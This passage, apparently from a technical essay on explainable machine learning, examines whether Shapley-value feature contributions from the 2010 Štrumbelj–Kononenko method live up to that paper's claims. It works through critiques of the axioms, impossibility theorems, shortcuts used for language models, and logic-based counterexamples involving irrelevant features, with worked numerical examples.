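Only the first model has an interaction. If you change x₁ to 0 there, the score falls by 1, and changing x₂ as well has no further effect. In the second model, each change lowers the score by 0.75, whatever the other feature is. The contributions don't tell you which model you have. (A score of −0.5 is outside the range that the 2010 paper allows. Adding 0.5 to every score in both models and dividing by 1.5 fixes this, and all four contributions become 1/4.)

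Efficiency and symmetry alone force this result, because the features are interchangeable in both models and the total is 3/4. Without efficiency, the numbers could differ. For example, the one-at-a-time formula that Štrumbelj and Kononenko rejected gives 1/2 each for the first model and 3/8 each for the second. The first pair adds up to more than 3/4, which shows that the features interact in that model.

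That formula fails on (1 OR 1), but the 2010 method already computes the missing information. Its interactions I(W) for x₁, x₂ and the pair are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/4 in the first model, and 3/8, 3/8 and 0 in the second. This difference disappears only in the last step, when the method divides the pair's interaction between x₁ and x₂. An analyst could print the large interactions next to the contributions, which would still satisfy efficiency.

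Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, ask why importance should add up when features interact. They also object that a Shapley value of 7.2 has no clear meaning, and that a value ten times as large needn't mean ten times the importance. Their Shapley value measures importance across a whole data set by averaging the drop in prediction error over many smaller models. A contribution to a single prediction is easier to interpret. A contribution of 0.2 means that replacing a random value of the feature with its actual value raises the score by 0.2 on average.

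Most of those smaller models predict badly, and Verdinelli and Wasserman see no reason to care about them. Their objection doesn't apply to the 2010 method, which trains no smaller models. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) makes a related suggestion about explanations, that contributions mislead because they average over sets of features that should not count. That may be right, but dropping sets is risky. In the model (a XOR b) OR (c XOR d), for example, all the credit comes from sets of intermediate size.

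Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, object to using Shapley values to choose which features to keep. In their taxicab game, three passengers share a ride. Their separate fares would be 3, 7 and 10, and a group pays the fare of whoever travels farthest. All three split the first 3 equally, the second and third passengers split the next 4, and the third pays the final 3. The Shapley values are therefore 1, 3 and 6.

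If the passengers are features and the fares are gains in accuracy, the third feature alone achieves the full gain of 10. The other two add nothing to it, yet their Shapley values total 4. Someone choosing features by their Shapley values might therefore keep all three when the third is enough.

For a single prediction, the same numbers look more reasonable. The first two features get credit for the information they would provide if you didn't know the third. Both inputs in (1 OR 1) get credit for the same reason, and anyone who agrees with Štrumbelj and Kononenko that 0 is the wrong answer there has accepted sharing credit in this way. The taxicab game shows that a contribution is a poor guide to which features you could leave out.

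### Symmetry and dummy

Symmetry is more attractive when the players are people than when they are features. It's clear who the people are, but whoever built the data table decided how many features there would be.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, show that duplicating a feature can change the contributions under conditional averaging. If the earlier example, x₁ AND x₂, gains a column x₃ that always equals x₂, the predictions stay the same and the total is still 3/4. But x₁ now gets 5/12 instead of 3/8, while x₂ and its copy get 1/6 each, or 1/3 together. Kumar and colleagues point out that if one of the copies is a sensitive feature, two fairness audits of the same function could produce different figures depending on which columns the auditors list.

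Uniform averaging doesn't avoid the problem. If the model tests all three columns, each gets a third of the total, so the share of x₁ falls from a half to a third. You could reply that a program with three inputs is a different program, and that an analyst who knows about the copy can treat the two columns as one player. Both replies are fair, but the axiom doesn't specify when to combine columns.

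Some researchers drop symmetry instead. *Asymmetric Shapley values* averages only over input orders that fit what the analyst knows about causes, for example with causes before their effects, so an input that exactly copies one earlier in the causal chain gets a contribution of zero. Kumar and colleagues consider this heavy dependence on prior knowledge a serious limitation. Dropping symmetry also means the contributions describe the model less well, since two inputs with identical roles in it can get different numbers.

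Hardly anyone objects to the dummy axiom, which gives zero to a feature that does nothing. The trouble is that people also assume the converse, that a feature given zero does nothing. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero to mean that eligibility criteria "had no effect" on patients' survival. The axiom doesn't justify this inference, because a feature that the model uses can also get zero.

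### Additivity

Additivity has the fewest defenders. Kumar and colleagues quote the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who call it "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". They add that the sum of two games has no particular meaning.

The averaging over baselines in *The Explanation Game* gives additivity a meaning. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) gives it another for whole data sets, where the values for two sets of cases add up to the values for the pooled set. This requires each coalition's payoff to be a total over cases rather than an average, and the values may not add up if the analyst retrains the model on the pooled data.

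Kumar and colleagues concede that linear models need additivity, because splitting the output equally among all features except null players would ignore the size of the coefficients. They argue that for models that are not additive, Shapley values are as uninformative as that equal split. Their example is a product of independent features that each average 0. For x₁x₂ at (10, 0.5), the output is 5 and each feature gets 2.5, but raising x₁ by 1 adds 0.5 to the output, while raising x₂ by 1 adds 10.

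The example is correct, but efficiency and symmetry already force the equal split, without additivity. Knowing only one value leaves the expected product at 0, so only the full coalition has a nonzero value, and the two features must share it equally. The games for (0.5, 10) and (10, 0.5) are identical, so any rule that uses only the game must give the same contributions in both cases.

Shapley values can also be informative about models with interactions, as another example from Kumar and colleagues happens to show. A beetle grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has either of two mutations. People asked to explain the wings prefer to cite the temperature, which is necessary, over a mutation, which the other mutation could have replaced. Kumar and colleagues consider this preference "fundamentally at odds" with dividing the prediction among the three causes.

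For a beetle with all three, uniform averaging gives a total of 5/8. The Shapley value assigns 11/24 to the temperature and 1/12 to each mutation, so the necessary cause gets more than five times as much as either replaceable one. An equal split would give each of the three 5/24. Efficiency, symmetry and dummy allow both divisions, so additivity is useful here because it rules out the equal split.

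Giving up these axioms means losing uniqueness. According to *Explaining by Removing*, methods that return a set of features instead of a number for each one satisfy versions of symmetry and dummy, but apparently not of efficiency or additivity, and the axioms they do satisfy don't single out any one method.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

People often want to know what would happen if a feature changed. Here are two models that score loan applicants by income band, with all five bands equally common:

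| Income band | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

An applicant in band 3 scores 0.6 with either model, and both models average 0.4. The models use only one feature, so efficiency requires its contribution to be 0.2 in both. But moving up to band 4 would raise the applicant's score to 0.8 in model A and lower it to 0.3 in model B.

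Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this happens with every method that is "complete" (their name for efficiency) and "linear". They use "linear" in a weak sense, requiring only that when a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's contribution is the same as if its function were the whole model. Efficiency then determines each contribution separately, as it did for income.

The theorem also requires that some of the data or baseline lie outside the neighbourhood of the case the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but linear models do not. Under these conditions, for any behaviour near the case and any number, the class contains a model that behaves that way and in which the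 feature's contribution equals that number.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's task as a test. The user sees only the contributions and must decide, say, whether the score rises or falls as a feature increases. The test's specificity is the chance of correctly answering "rises", and its sensitivity is the chance of correctly answering "falls", each taken for the model on which the user does worst. A user who ignores the contributions and answers "falls" at random 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which add up to 1. "No better than random guessing" means that no user who relies on the contributions can get a sum above 1. For example, a user who is right about every falling model at least 90% of the time is right about some rising model at most 10% of the time.

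This is a worst case over a huge class of models, many of which nobody would train, so it doesn't follow that users are wrong half the time. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied more typical cases. They prove that for a simple family of one-feature curves with a random coefficient, the sign of the contribution disagrees with the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets and tested how well explanation methods predict whether raising or lowering a feature, by up to a tenth of its range, would increase the output more. SHAP was close to random guessing on almost all the data sets. Simpler methods such as the gradient (the model's rate of change at the case) sometimes did much better on the five tabular data sets, but no method did on the image data sets.

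The experiments make it hard to dismiss the theorem as a curiosity, but they test contributions for something contributions don't measure. A contribution compares a case with the average, which may be far from that case. Kumar and colleagues give an example in which a person's only feature has the best possible value. That value correctly gets a large positive contribution, but any change to it would lower the score. The 2010 paper's statement that a contribution's sign shows whether a value pushes the output up or down is correct for this person if "up" means up from the average.

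But users are unlikely to distinguish between the two questions. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

Anyone who wants to know how a change to the input would affect the output can make the change and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a user who asks whether changing ten pixels by 5% would change the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the inputs do, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect an output change that large over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Computing a single contribution can take 130,000 runs by the 2010 formula.

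In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove another impossibility theorem, which applies only to whole data sets. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful to each model, stable when the model is retrained, and free of ties. Two equally good models may rely on different members of a correlated pair, so a faithful ranking has to change with the model. In their survey of 77 public data sets, 68% had rankings with this instability.

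Caraker and colleagues don't regard this as a criticism of SHAP, and the 2010 axioms don't include it. Štrumbelj and Kononenko wanted to explain a given model, so contributions should differ when two models rely on different copies of a feature.

### Rival axioms

Verdinelli and Wasserman propose three axioms of their own for importance across a data set:

- A feature's importance is zero if and only if the prediction function doesn't depend on it.
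- Importance doesn't depend on how the feature is correlated with the others.
- In a linear model, importance is the square of the feature's coefficient.

The Shapley values they study, which use conditional averages, break the first two. If the outcome depends on only one of d features but all of them are perfectly correlated, that feature's Shapley value is its squared coefficient divided by d, which is close to zero when d is large.

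The 2010 game treats features as independent, so correlation does not affect its contributions. In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its coefficient times its value minus its average. For a feature with a variance of 1, the squared contribution averaged over cases equals the squared coefficient, so the third axiom fits too.

When applied to single predictions, the "only if" half of the first axiom, which allows a contribution of 0 only if the function doesn't depend on the feature, conflicts with efficiency. Efficiency requires the contributions to add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. If a model has one feature and its output for some case equals the average, that feature must get a contribution of 0 even though the function depends on it. A user who wants zero to mean "not used" therefore has to give up efficiency.

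Verdinelli and Wasserman call removing the effect of correlation "a Faustian bargain", because it requires the model's predictions for combinations of feature values that rarely occur in the data. They recommend a version of LOCO, which measures how much worse predictions get when the analyst leaves out one feature and refits the model. LOCO is the counterpart, for a whole data set, of ignoring one feature at a time. Plain LOCO gives two identical features an importance of 0 each. Their version divides that importance by the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. For an exact copy that part is also 0, so the copy's importance is undefined.

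Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, compare these axioms with Shapley's and find both sets too restrictive. They doubt that importance should always ignore correlation. For example, a house's floor area and its number of rooms carry much the same information about its price. Someone interested in what each feature adds on its own would want to give both less importance, while someone who only wants good predictions might not.

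They replace both lists with a single axiom: a feature has zero importance if and only if it provides no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide. SAGE, which computes Shapley values for a model's accuracy over a data set, violates this axiom when it uses conditional averages. In their demonstration, two features have a correlation of 0.6 and the outcome depends on only one of them, but the other gets credit too. SAGE with marginal averages satisfies the axiom, so their objection is to one choice of game, not to Shapley's axioms.

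Their axiom has a weakness that a reader of the 2010 paper would expect. If two features are identical, neither adds anything to the other, so both must get zero, however much the outcome depends on them. Reyero Lobo and colleagues avoid this by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others. That assumption is reasonable for choosing features for a scientific study, but a method for explaining single predictions has to work with whatever features the model uses. Their axiom also specifies only when importance is zero, so it doesn't determine whether a feature's importance should be 0.2 or 0.3.

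### What shortcuts for language models give up

Analysts often break the axioms to save time. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) examine this in *llmSHAP* for large language models, whose answers to the same prompt can vary. The features are parts of a prompt, such as a patient's symptoms. The worth of a coalition of symptoms is the similarity between the model's answer to a prompt with only those symptoms and its answer to the full prompt.

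| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley formula, new answer every time | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley formula, one stored answer per coalition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window | No | No | Yes |
| Leaving out one feature at a time | No | Yes | Yes |

Naudot and colleagues leave out additivity because they never combine games. With ten symptoms, calling the model again each time a coalition's worth is needed takes 10,240 calls. Efficiency then fails because the worth of the same coalition enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and two different answers don't cancel. The "yes" for dummy is also of limited value, because the axiom applies only if adding the symptom leaves every measured worth exactly the same, and random variation makes that unlikely even for a symptom that the model ignores.

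The sliding window applies the Shapley formula to a few neighbouring features at a time, keeps all the others in the prompt, and averages each feature's contributions over the windows that contain it. With a window of three, ten symptoms need at most 64 different prompts. But like leaving out one feature at a time, this method can give too little credit to features that can replace each other. Suppose there are three symptoms, either of the first two is enough for the diagnosis, and the window covers two. In the first window, the first two symptoms get 1/2 each. In the second, the first symptom is always present, so the second adds nothing. The first symptom therefore averages 1/2 and the second 1/4, although they are interchangeable, and 1/4 of the total is left unassigned. A window of one is the same as leaving out one feature at a time, and both symptoms get 0, as in (1 OR 1).

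Storing one answer for each coalition cuts the calls from 10,240 to 1,024 and satisfies all three axioms in the table. But the stored answers are a single random draw, and another run could produce different contributions that also satisfy the axioms. Naudot and colleagues warn that users may conclude that the model is less random than it is.

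## The view that logic refutes the 2010 claims

Most critics of the axioms doubt that an explanation should satisfy them. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) instead argue in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that the contributions misrepresent basic facts about the classifier. They use uniform averaging, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko did, and calculate the contributions exactly, so sampling error can't explain their results.

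Huang and Marques-Silva object to two claims in the 2010 paper: that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of 0, and that the contributions are sure to show "any effect the features might have" on the output. The 2010 paper does not define "influence" or "effect", so they take both words in their ordinary sense. In that sense, they argue, a feature has no influence if it is never needed, either to guarantee the prediction or to change it.

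### Relevant and irrelevant features

Suppose a classifier κ gives the case v = (v₁, …, vₙ) the label c. A set of features X is sufficient for this prediction if fixing those features at their actual values guarantees the label:

κ(x) = c for every input x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X.

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if you drop any of its features. It gives a rule that if these features have these values, the label is c. A contrastive explanation is a set of features whose values you can change to get a different label while leaving the other features alone, and no smaller set inside it is enough. The first explains why the classifier predicted c, and the second explains why it didn't predict something else.

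In the (1 OR 1) problem, either value guarantees a result of 1, so each is an abductive explanation by itself. The result becomes 0 only if both values change, so the pair is the only contrastive explanation.

A feature is relevant to a prediction if it occurs in at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. Both inputs of (1 OR 1) are therefore relevant, which is the result that Štrumbelj and Kononenko wanted and the older methods failed to produce. Huang and Marques-Silva adopted this definition from 1990s research on logic-based abduction.

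Defining relevance by contrastive explanations would make the same features relevant. Suppose feature i belongs to an abductive explanation X. The rest of X does not guarantee the label, so some input agrees with the case on the rest of X but gets a different label. The features on which this input differs from the case must contain a contrastive explanation Y. Since fixing all of X guarantees the label, Y must include a member of X. The only member of X that differs is i, so i belongs to Y. A similar argument works in the other direction.

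Huang and Marques-Silva connect relevance to adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ slightly from a case but get a different label. They measure the difference by which features change, and call a set of changes minimal if no smaller set inside it can alter the label. They prove that a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal set. Changing the label therefore never requires changing an irrelevant feature. An irrelevant feature is also never needed to guarantee the label, because any sufficient set that includes one contains a smaller sufficient set without it.

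### Contributions for irrelevant features

One of Huang and Marques-Silva's counterexamples has three yes-or-no features. The classifier computes x₁ AND x₂ when x₃ = 0, and x₁ when x₃ = 1. This is the same as x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃), the rule for the beetle's long wings, where x₁ is the right temperature and x₂ and x₃ are the two mutations. The case is (0, 0, 1), a beetle at the wrong temperature with only the second mutation, and the classifier predicts 0, or short wings.

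At the wrong temperature the wings stay short whatever mutations the beetle has, so temperature alone, {1}, is sufficient. Knowing both mutations is not sufficient, because a beetle with the second mutation would grow long wings at the right temperature. The only abductive explanation is therefore {1}, which makes temperature relevant and both mutations irrelevant.

| Known values | Average output | Worth |
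|---|---|---|
| None | 3/8 | 0 |
| x₁ = 0 | 0 | −3/8 |
| x₂ = 0 | 1/4 | −1/8 |
| x₃ = 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 | 0 | −3/8 |
| x₁ = 0, x₃ = 1 | 0 | −3/8 |
| x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| All three | 0 | −3/8 |

With the usual weights for three players (1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3), the contributions are

φ₁ = (1/3)(−3/8) + (1/6)(−1/4) + (1/6)(−1/2) + (1/3)(−1/2) = −10/24

φ₂ = (1/3)(−1/8) + (1/6)(0) + (1/6)(0) + (1/3)(0) = −1/24

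φ₃ = (1/3)(1/8) + (1/6)(0) + (1/6)(1/4) + (1/3)(0) = 2/24.

The contributions to the score for long wings add up to −9/24, the difference between the prediction of 0 and the average of 3/8. For the short-wing score, the signs would be reversed. No change in the two mutations could have given this beetle long wings, yet both get nonzero contributions. If "no influence" means irrelevance, the 2010 sentence about such features is false.

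The contributions of the mutations come entirely from coalitions that don't include temperature, because knowing the temperature makes the prediction certain. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that, in general, no feature can add anything to a coalition that already guarantees the prediction.

The example doesn't require equal weights for all inputs. If the features are independent and pᵢ is the frequency of xᵢ = 1, the second mutation adds p₁(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) to the empty coalition and p₁(1 − p₃) to the coalition {2}. Both amounts are positive unless some frequency is 0 or 1, so φ₃ is positive too.

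Temperature still gets by far the largest contribution, so a user who looked only at the top of the ranking would not be misled. *Explainability is NOT a Game* gives a worse case, with four yes-or-no features. The model is a decision tree that outputs 1 when x₁ = 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1, and outputs 0 otherwise. For the case (0, 0, 0, 0) the output is 0, and flipping any one of x₂, x₃ and x₄ makes it 1, so each of these three features is a contrastive explanation by itself. The only abductive explanation is {2, 3, 4}, since the output is 0 when all three are 0, whatever x₁ is, and x₁ is therefore irrelevant.

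| Other features known when x₁ joins | Average output before | Average output after | Added by x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| One | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a random order, the irrelevant feature x₁ is equally likely to join at each of these four stages, so its contribution is the average of the last column, 11/64, or about 0.172. The four contributions must sum to 0 − 3/16 = −12/64, which leaves −23/64 for the three relevant features. These are interchangeable, so each gets −23/192, or about −0.120.

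A user who reads contributions as the 2010 paper recommends would conclude that x₁ has the largest influence on this prediction. The opposite sign of x₁'s contribution means that x₁ = 0 pulls the output towards 1, but *Explainability is NOT a Game* argues that this does not justify the contribution's size, because x₁ plays no part in changing the prediction to 1 either.

### A relevant feature with a contribution of zero

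The version of *Explainability is NOT a Game* in *Communications of the ACM* uses a hypothetical example in which a college has a model that predicts how many extracurricular activities each student takes part in. The model predicts 1 for every honours student. Among the other students, it predicts 7 for arts students from urban households, 4 for the remaining arts students, and 0 for those who don't study arts.

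One example is an honours student from an urban household who studies sciences. The model predicts 1 for every honours student, so only a change in honours status can alter this prediction. Létoffé and colleagues calculate the contributions as 0 for honours status, 1/12 for the urban household and −1/2 for studying sciences. These contributions attribute the whole difference between the prediction and the average of 17/12 to the two features that don't matter to this prediction.

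This calculation works only if the labels are numbers that you can meaningfully average. Regression models always meet that condition because they predict quantities. Létoffé and colleagues give an even smaller example, a regression model with two yes-or-no features. Its output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1, 3/2 for the input (0,1) and −1/2 for (0,0). The prediction to be explained is the one for (1,1).

| Known values | Average output |
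|---|---|
| None | 3/4 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 5/4 |
| Both | 1 |

Only x₁ is relevant, since x₁ = 1 fixes the output at 1 and x₂ = 1 does not. But x₁ adds 1/4 when it joins first and −1/4 when second, so its contribution is 0. The irrelevant feature x₂ adds 1/2 when it joins first and 0 when second, so its contribution is 1/4.

You can make as many examples like this as you want. Huang and Marques-Silva let the output be α whenever x₁ = 1, β for (0,1) and γ for (0,0). The contributions for (1,1) are then

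φ₁ = α/2 − 3β/8 − γ/8 and φ₂ = (β − γ)/8.

So when α = (3β + γ)/4, x₁ gets a contribution of 0, and x₂ gets a nonzero contribution as long as β and γ differ. For example, with α = 3/4, β = 1 and γ = 0, the contributions are 0 and 1/8, and every output lies between 0 and 1, as the 2010 definition of a classifier requires.

These functions jump from one value to another, whereas many regression models change gradually. Létoffé and colleagues therefore define relevance so that it also covers models with continuous inputs and outputs. They count two outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a threshold δ, which can be 0. They also consider models that are Lipschitz continuous, meaning the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Such models are less sensitive to tiny changes in an input.

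Smoothness doesn't remove the problem. Let both features take any value between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and let

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 + (1 − x₁)(2x₂ − 3/2).

This function is Lipschitz continuous on that range and agrees with the small example at all four corners. The four averages in the table don't change, so the contributions for (1,1) are still 0 and 1/4. Setting x₁ = 1 still guarantees an output of 1, while setting x₂ = 1 allows any output from 1 to 3/2. x₁ is therefore still the only relevant feature for any δ below 1/2.

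### Functions with any number of features

Huang and Marques-Silva found their first counterexamples by having a computer search all functions of three or four yes-or-no features. They also show how to build counterexamples of any size, so the problem is not limited to small functions.

The construction uses two different functions g and h of the same m features, neither of them constant, where h is 1 whenever g is 1. An added feature acts as a switch, so the new function computes g when the switch is 0 and h when it is 1. In the case considered, the switch is 1 and h is 0, so g is also 0. In the beetle example, g is x₁ AND x₂, h is x₁, and the switch is x₃.

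The switch is irrelevant to this prediction. Suppose a set containing the switch guarantees the output 0. Then h is 0 whatever values the features outside the set take. Because h is 1 whenever g is 1, g must also be 0 for all those values. The output is therefore 0 in either position of the switch, so the set is sufficient without the switch.

But the switch gets a positive contribution. When it joins a coalition, it raises the average output by half the average amount by which h exceeds g, given the values already known. This increase is never negative, and it is positive for the empty coalition because g and h differ somewhere. The Shapley value gives every coalition a positive weight, so the weighted increases add up to a positive contribution.

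The four-feature example also extends to any size. Take m features and a switch, where m is at least 3, and let the output be 1 only if the switch is on and exactly one of the m features differs from its value in the case. All m features are relevant and the switch is not, but the switch gets

(1/(m + 1)) · (1 − (m + 2)/2^(m+1)),

which is 11/64 for m = 3. All the contributions shrink as m grows, but those of the relevant features shrink faster. Ignoring signs, the switch gets about 1.4 times as much as each relevant feature for m = 3. For m = 10 it gets about 9.5 times as much, 0.090 against −0.0095. A further construction switches between two copies of the same function, so that the effects of the switch cancel and it gets 0 although it is relevant.

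The proofs don't establish that such functions are common. For irrelevant features with a nonzero contribution, the constructions guarantee roughly 2^(2^(n−1)) functions of n features. There are 2^(2^n) functions in all, so the guaranteed share shrinks rapidly as n grows. For n = 4, the guarantee is about 250 of the 65,536 functions. The computer search found 65,320, so the small guaranteed share doesn't show that such functions are rare either.

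### How often irrelevant features outrank relevant ones

Huang and Marques-Silva hold that even one counterexample makes a theory unsound, so by their standard the 2010 guarantee fails however rare these cases are. Someone who uses contributions to review a model's decisions will still want to know how often the ranking is wrong.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* reports tests of all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features on all 16 inputs. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature gets a larger contribution than a relevant one, ignoring signs, for at least one input. The problem is less common when counted by input, occurring in 105,184 of the 1,048,544 combinations of function and input, or about one in ten. An irrelevant feature ranks first in only 1,664 of all the combinations, or 0.16%.

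Hardly any of these functions resemble a model someone would train, so Huang and Marques-Silva also tested models built from data. In their first paper, they trained decision trees on six data sets with yes-or-no features and checked every possible input, from 64 to 1,024 per data set. Depending on the data set, an irrelevant feature ranked above a relevant one for 3.1% to 59.4% of inputs. The SHAP software introduced further errors, since its ranking matched the exact ranking for only 113 of the 3,200 inputs.

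Huang and Marques-Silva then turned to models whose features can have more than two values. They took one decision tree from a study of meningitis diagnosis and another, which predicts whether a melon is ripe, from a textbook by Zhi-Hua Zhou. They also built five decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can rejoin.

| Model | Inputs tested | Inputs with an irrelevant feature above a relevant one |
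|---|---|---|
| Meningitis tree | All 768 | 151 (19.7%) |
| Melon tree | All 486 | 82 (16.9%) |
| First diagram | 200 at random | 23 (11.5%) |
| Second diagram | 200 at random | 49 (24.5%) |
| Third diagram | 200 at random | 64 (32%) |
| Fourth diagram | 200 at random | 64 (32%) |
| Fifth diagram | All 66 | 22 (33.3%) |

The fifth diagram must be the one for patients recovering from surgery, because only that data set has 66 usable cases. The paper lists the other four data sets in the order cars, Monks1, Monks2 and Monks3. If the results are in the same order, the car data had the lowest rate and Monks2 and Monks3 tied at 32%.

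The Monks1 rule (the first two features are equal or the fifth equals 1) never produces a misleading ranking. When the first two are equal and the fifth is not 1, the fifth is irrelevant and gets −1/9, while the first two get 11/36 each. When the fifth is 1 and the first two differ, the first two are irrelevant and get −1/24 each, while the fifth gets 7/12. In the remaining cases all three are relevant, and the features that the rule doesn't use always get 0. Since all five diagrams produced some misleading rankings, the one for Monks1 can't have computed the rule exactly. The percentages describe these diagrams, and a more accurate model of the same data could produce fewer misleading rankings.

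The meningitis tree shows what a doctor might see. One patient is over five years old and has a headache but no vomiting and no petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin). The tree predicts the disease. Being over five and not vomiting are together enough to guarantee this prediction, and so are being over five and living in a rural area. Petechiae are irrelevant, because the prediction would be the same with or without them. But their absence gets a contribution of −0.143, while the absence of vomiting and the rural area get 0.045 each. (The paper also calls neck stiffness relevant here, although it occurs in neither of the two abductive explanations listed.)

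For another patient and the same tree, the area where the patient lives is relevant but gets a contribution of 0, while the patient's sex is irrelevant but gets 0.0004. This difference is too small to notice, so the petechiae case is much more worrying.

All these contributions are calculated as if every combination of feature values were equally likely. The percentages for the two published trees also weight every combination equally, because the 768 and 486 inputs are all the combinations that the features allow. A hospital would see some of the 768 kinds of patient every week and never see others, so 19.7% is not an estimate of the share of real patients who would get a misleading ranking. Other ways of filling in missing values might not help. Huang and Marques-Silva report that the problems were far more frequent in their first experiments with fixed baselines on yes-or-no classifiers.

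## Whether the counterexamples refute the 2010 claims

The arithmetic in the counterexamples is correct. What they refute depends on the word "influence", which Štrumbelj and Kononenko used without defining. It could mean at least three things:

- Use. A feature has influence if changing it alone would change the model's output for some input, though not necessarily for this one.
- Shifting an average. A feature has influence if learning its value changes the average output for at least one coalition, so that it is not a null player.
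- Guaranteeing. A feature has influence if it belongs to an abductive explanation of this prediction, so that it is relevant.

In the example of the beetle at the wrong temperature, the model uses both mutations, and learning about either one shifts an average. But neither mutation helps to guarantee short wings, because the temperature alone guarantees them.

If the output is a 0/1 score for the predicted label, guaranteeing is the strictest of the three meanings. For any feature in an abductive explanation, the average score is 1 when you know the whole explanation and below 1 when you know all of it except that feature. So every relevant feature shifts an average. Under uniform averaging, only features the model uses can shift an average.

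When features are yes-or-no, a model uses a feature exactly when that feature shifts an average. Suppose a feature is a null player for some case. If all the other features are known, flipping the null player can't change the output. If one other feature is unknown, the average covers both of that feature's values. Flipping the null player doesn't change the output at the actual value, so it can't change the output at the other value either, or the average would shift. Adding unknown features one at a time extends this to every input, so the model never uses the null player. The dispute over yes-or-no functions is therefore about features that the model uses but that the prediction being explained doesn't need.

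### The 2010 sentences under each meaning

| 2010 claim | Use | Shifting an average | Guaranteeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature with no influence gets 0 | True | True | False |
| Feature values with identical influence get equal contributions | True | True | False |
| The contributions reflect any effect | False | False | False |
| A larger contribution means a larger influence | False | True only by definition | False |

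No counterexample can break the dummy axiom, because the contributions are Shapley values. The axiom gives 0 to null players, and the irrelevant features in these examples are not null players. For instance, the beetle's second mutation raises the average score for long wings when you know nothing else. The counterexamples refute only Štrumbelj and Kononenko's paraphrase of the axiom, and only if "no influence" means irrelevance.

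The paraphrase is still useful if "influence" means that the model uses the feature, because a nonzero contribution in the 2010 game proves that it does. For example, if an applicant's sex gets a contribution of 0.01, the lender's model uses sex, even if sex is irrelevant to this applicant's result. The same is true of contributions estimated by sampling, because every sample for an unused feature is exactly 0.

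The counterexamples are much stronger evidence against the claim about "any effect". Huang and Marques-Silva give a function of three yes-or-no features that equals x₁ when x₃ = 0 and x₂ when x₃ = 1. They explain its output of 1 for the input (1, 1, 1).

| Known values | Average output | Change on learning that x₃ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 0 |
| x₁ = 1 | 3/4 | −1/4 |
| x₂ = 1 | 3/4 | +1/4 |
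| x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 | 1 | 0 |

If you know only that x₁ = 1, learning that x₃ = 1 lowers your estimate of the output, because the output now depends on x₂, which you don't know. If you know only that x₂ = 1, learning that x₃ = 1 raises your estimate, because the output is then certain. These two changes have the same weight, 1/6, and they cancel, so x₃ gets a contribution of 0. The other two features get 1/8 and 3/8.

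The model uses x₃, x₃ shifts two averages, and x₃ is relevant because x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 1 together guarantee the output. But its contribution is 0, so the "any effect" sentence is false under all three meanings. This is the most damaging counterexample because it doesn't depend on the logical definition of relevance.

The chart has no bar for x₃, even though the value of x₃ affects the contributions of x₁ and x₂, which swap to 3/8 and 1/8 for the case (1, 1, 0). On a lenient reading, the list therefore shows the effect of x₃, but only through the other two features.

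The same function tests the sentence about identical influence. The input (1, 1, 1) has two abductive explanations, {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Features 1 and 3 play identical parts in guaranteeing the output, since either one guarantees it together with feature 2, yet their Shapley contributions are 1/8 and 0. If influence means use, the sentence holds by the symmetry axiom, provided that "identical" means that swapping the two features never changes the output and that both have the same value in the input being explained.

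To test the claim about larger contributions, you could measure use by how often changing a feature changes the output. Each of the three features does so for half of the inputs, but their contributions are 1/8, 3/8 and 0. If you measure influence by shifts in averages, the claim is true only if you weight and add the shifts exactly as the Shapley value does, which makes influence and contribution the same number. If influence means guaranteeing the output, the four-feature example refutes the claim, because the irrelevant feature ranks first.

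The 2010 sampling program also produces the variance of its samples, which would have revealed that the model uses x₃. For x₃, one sample in twelve is +1, one in twelve is −1, and the rest are 0, so they average 0 but have a variance of 1/6. For an unused feature, the variance is 0.

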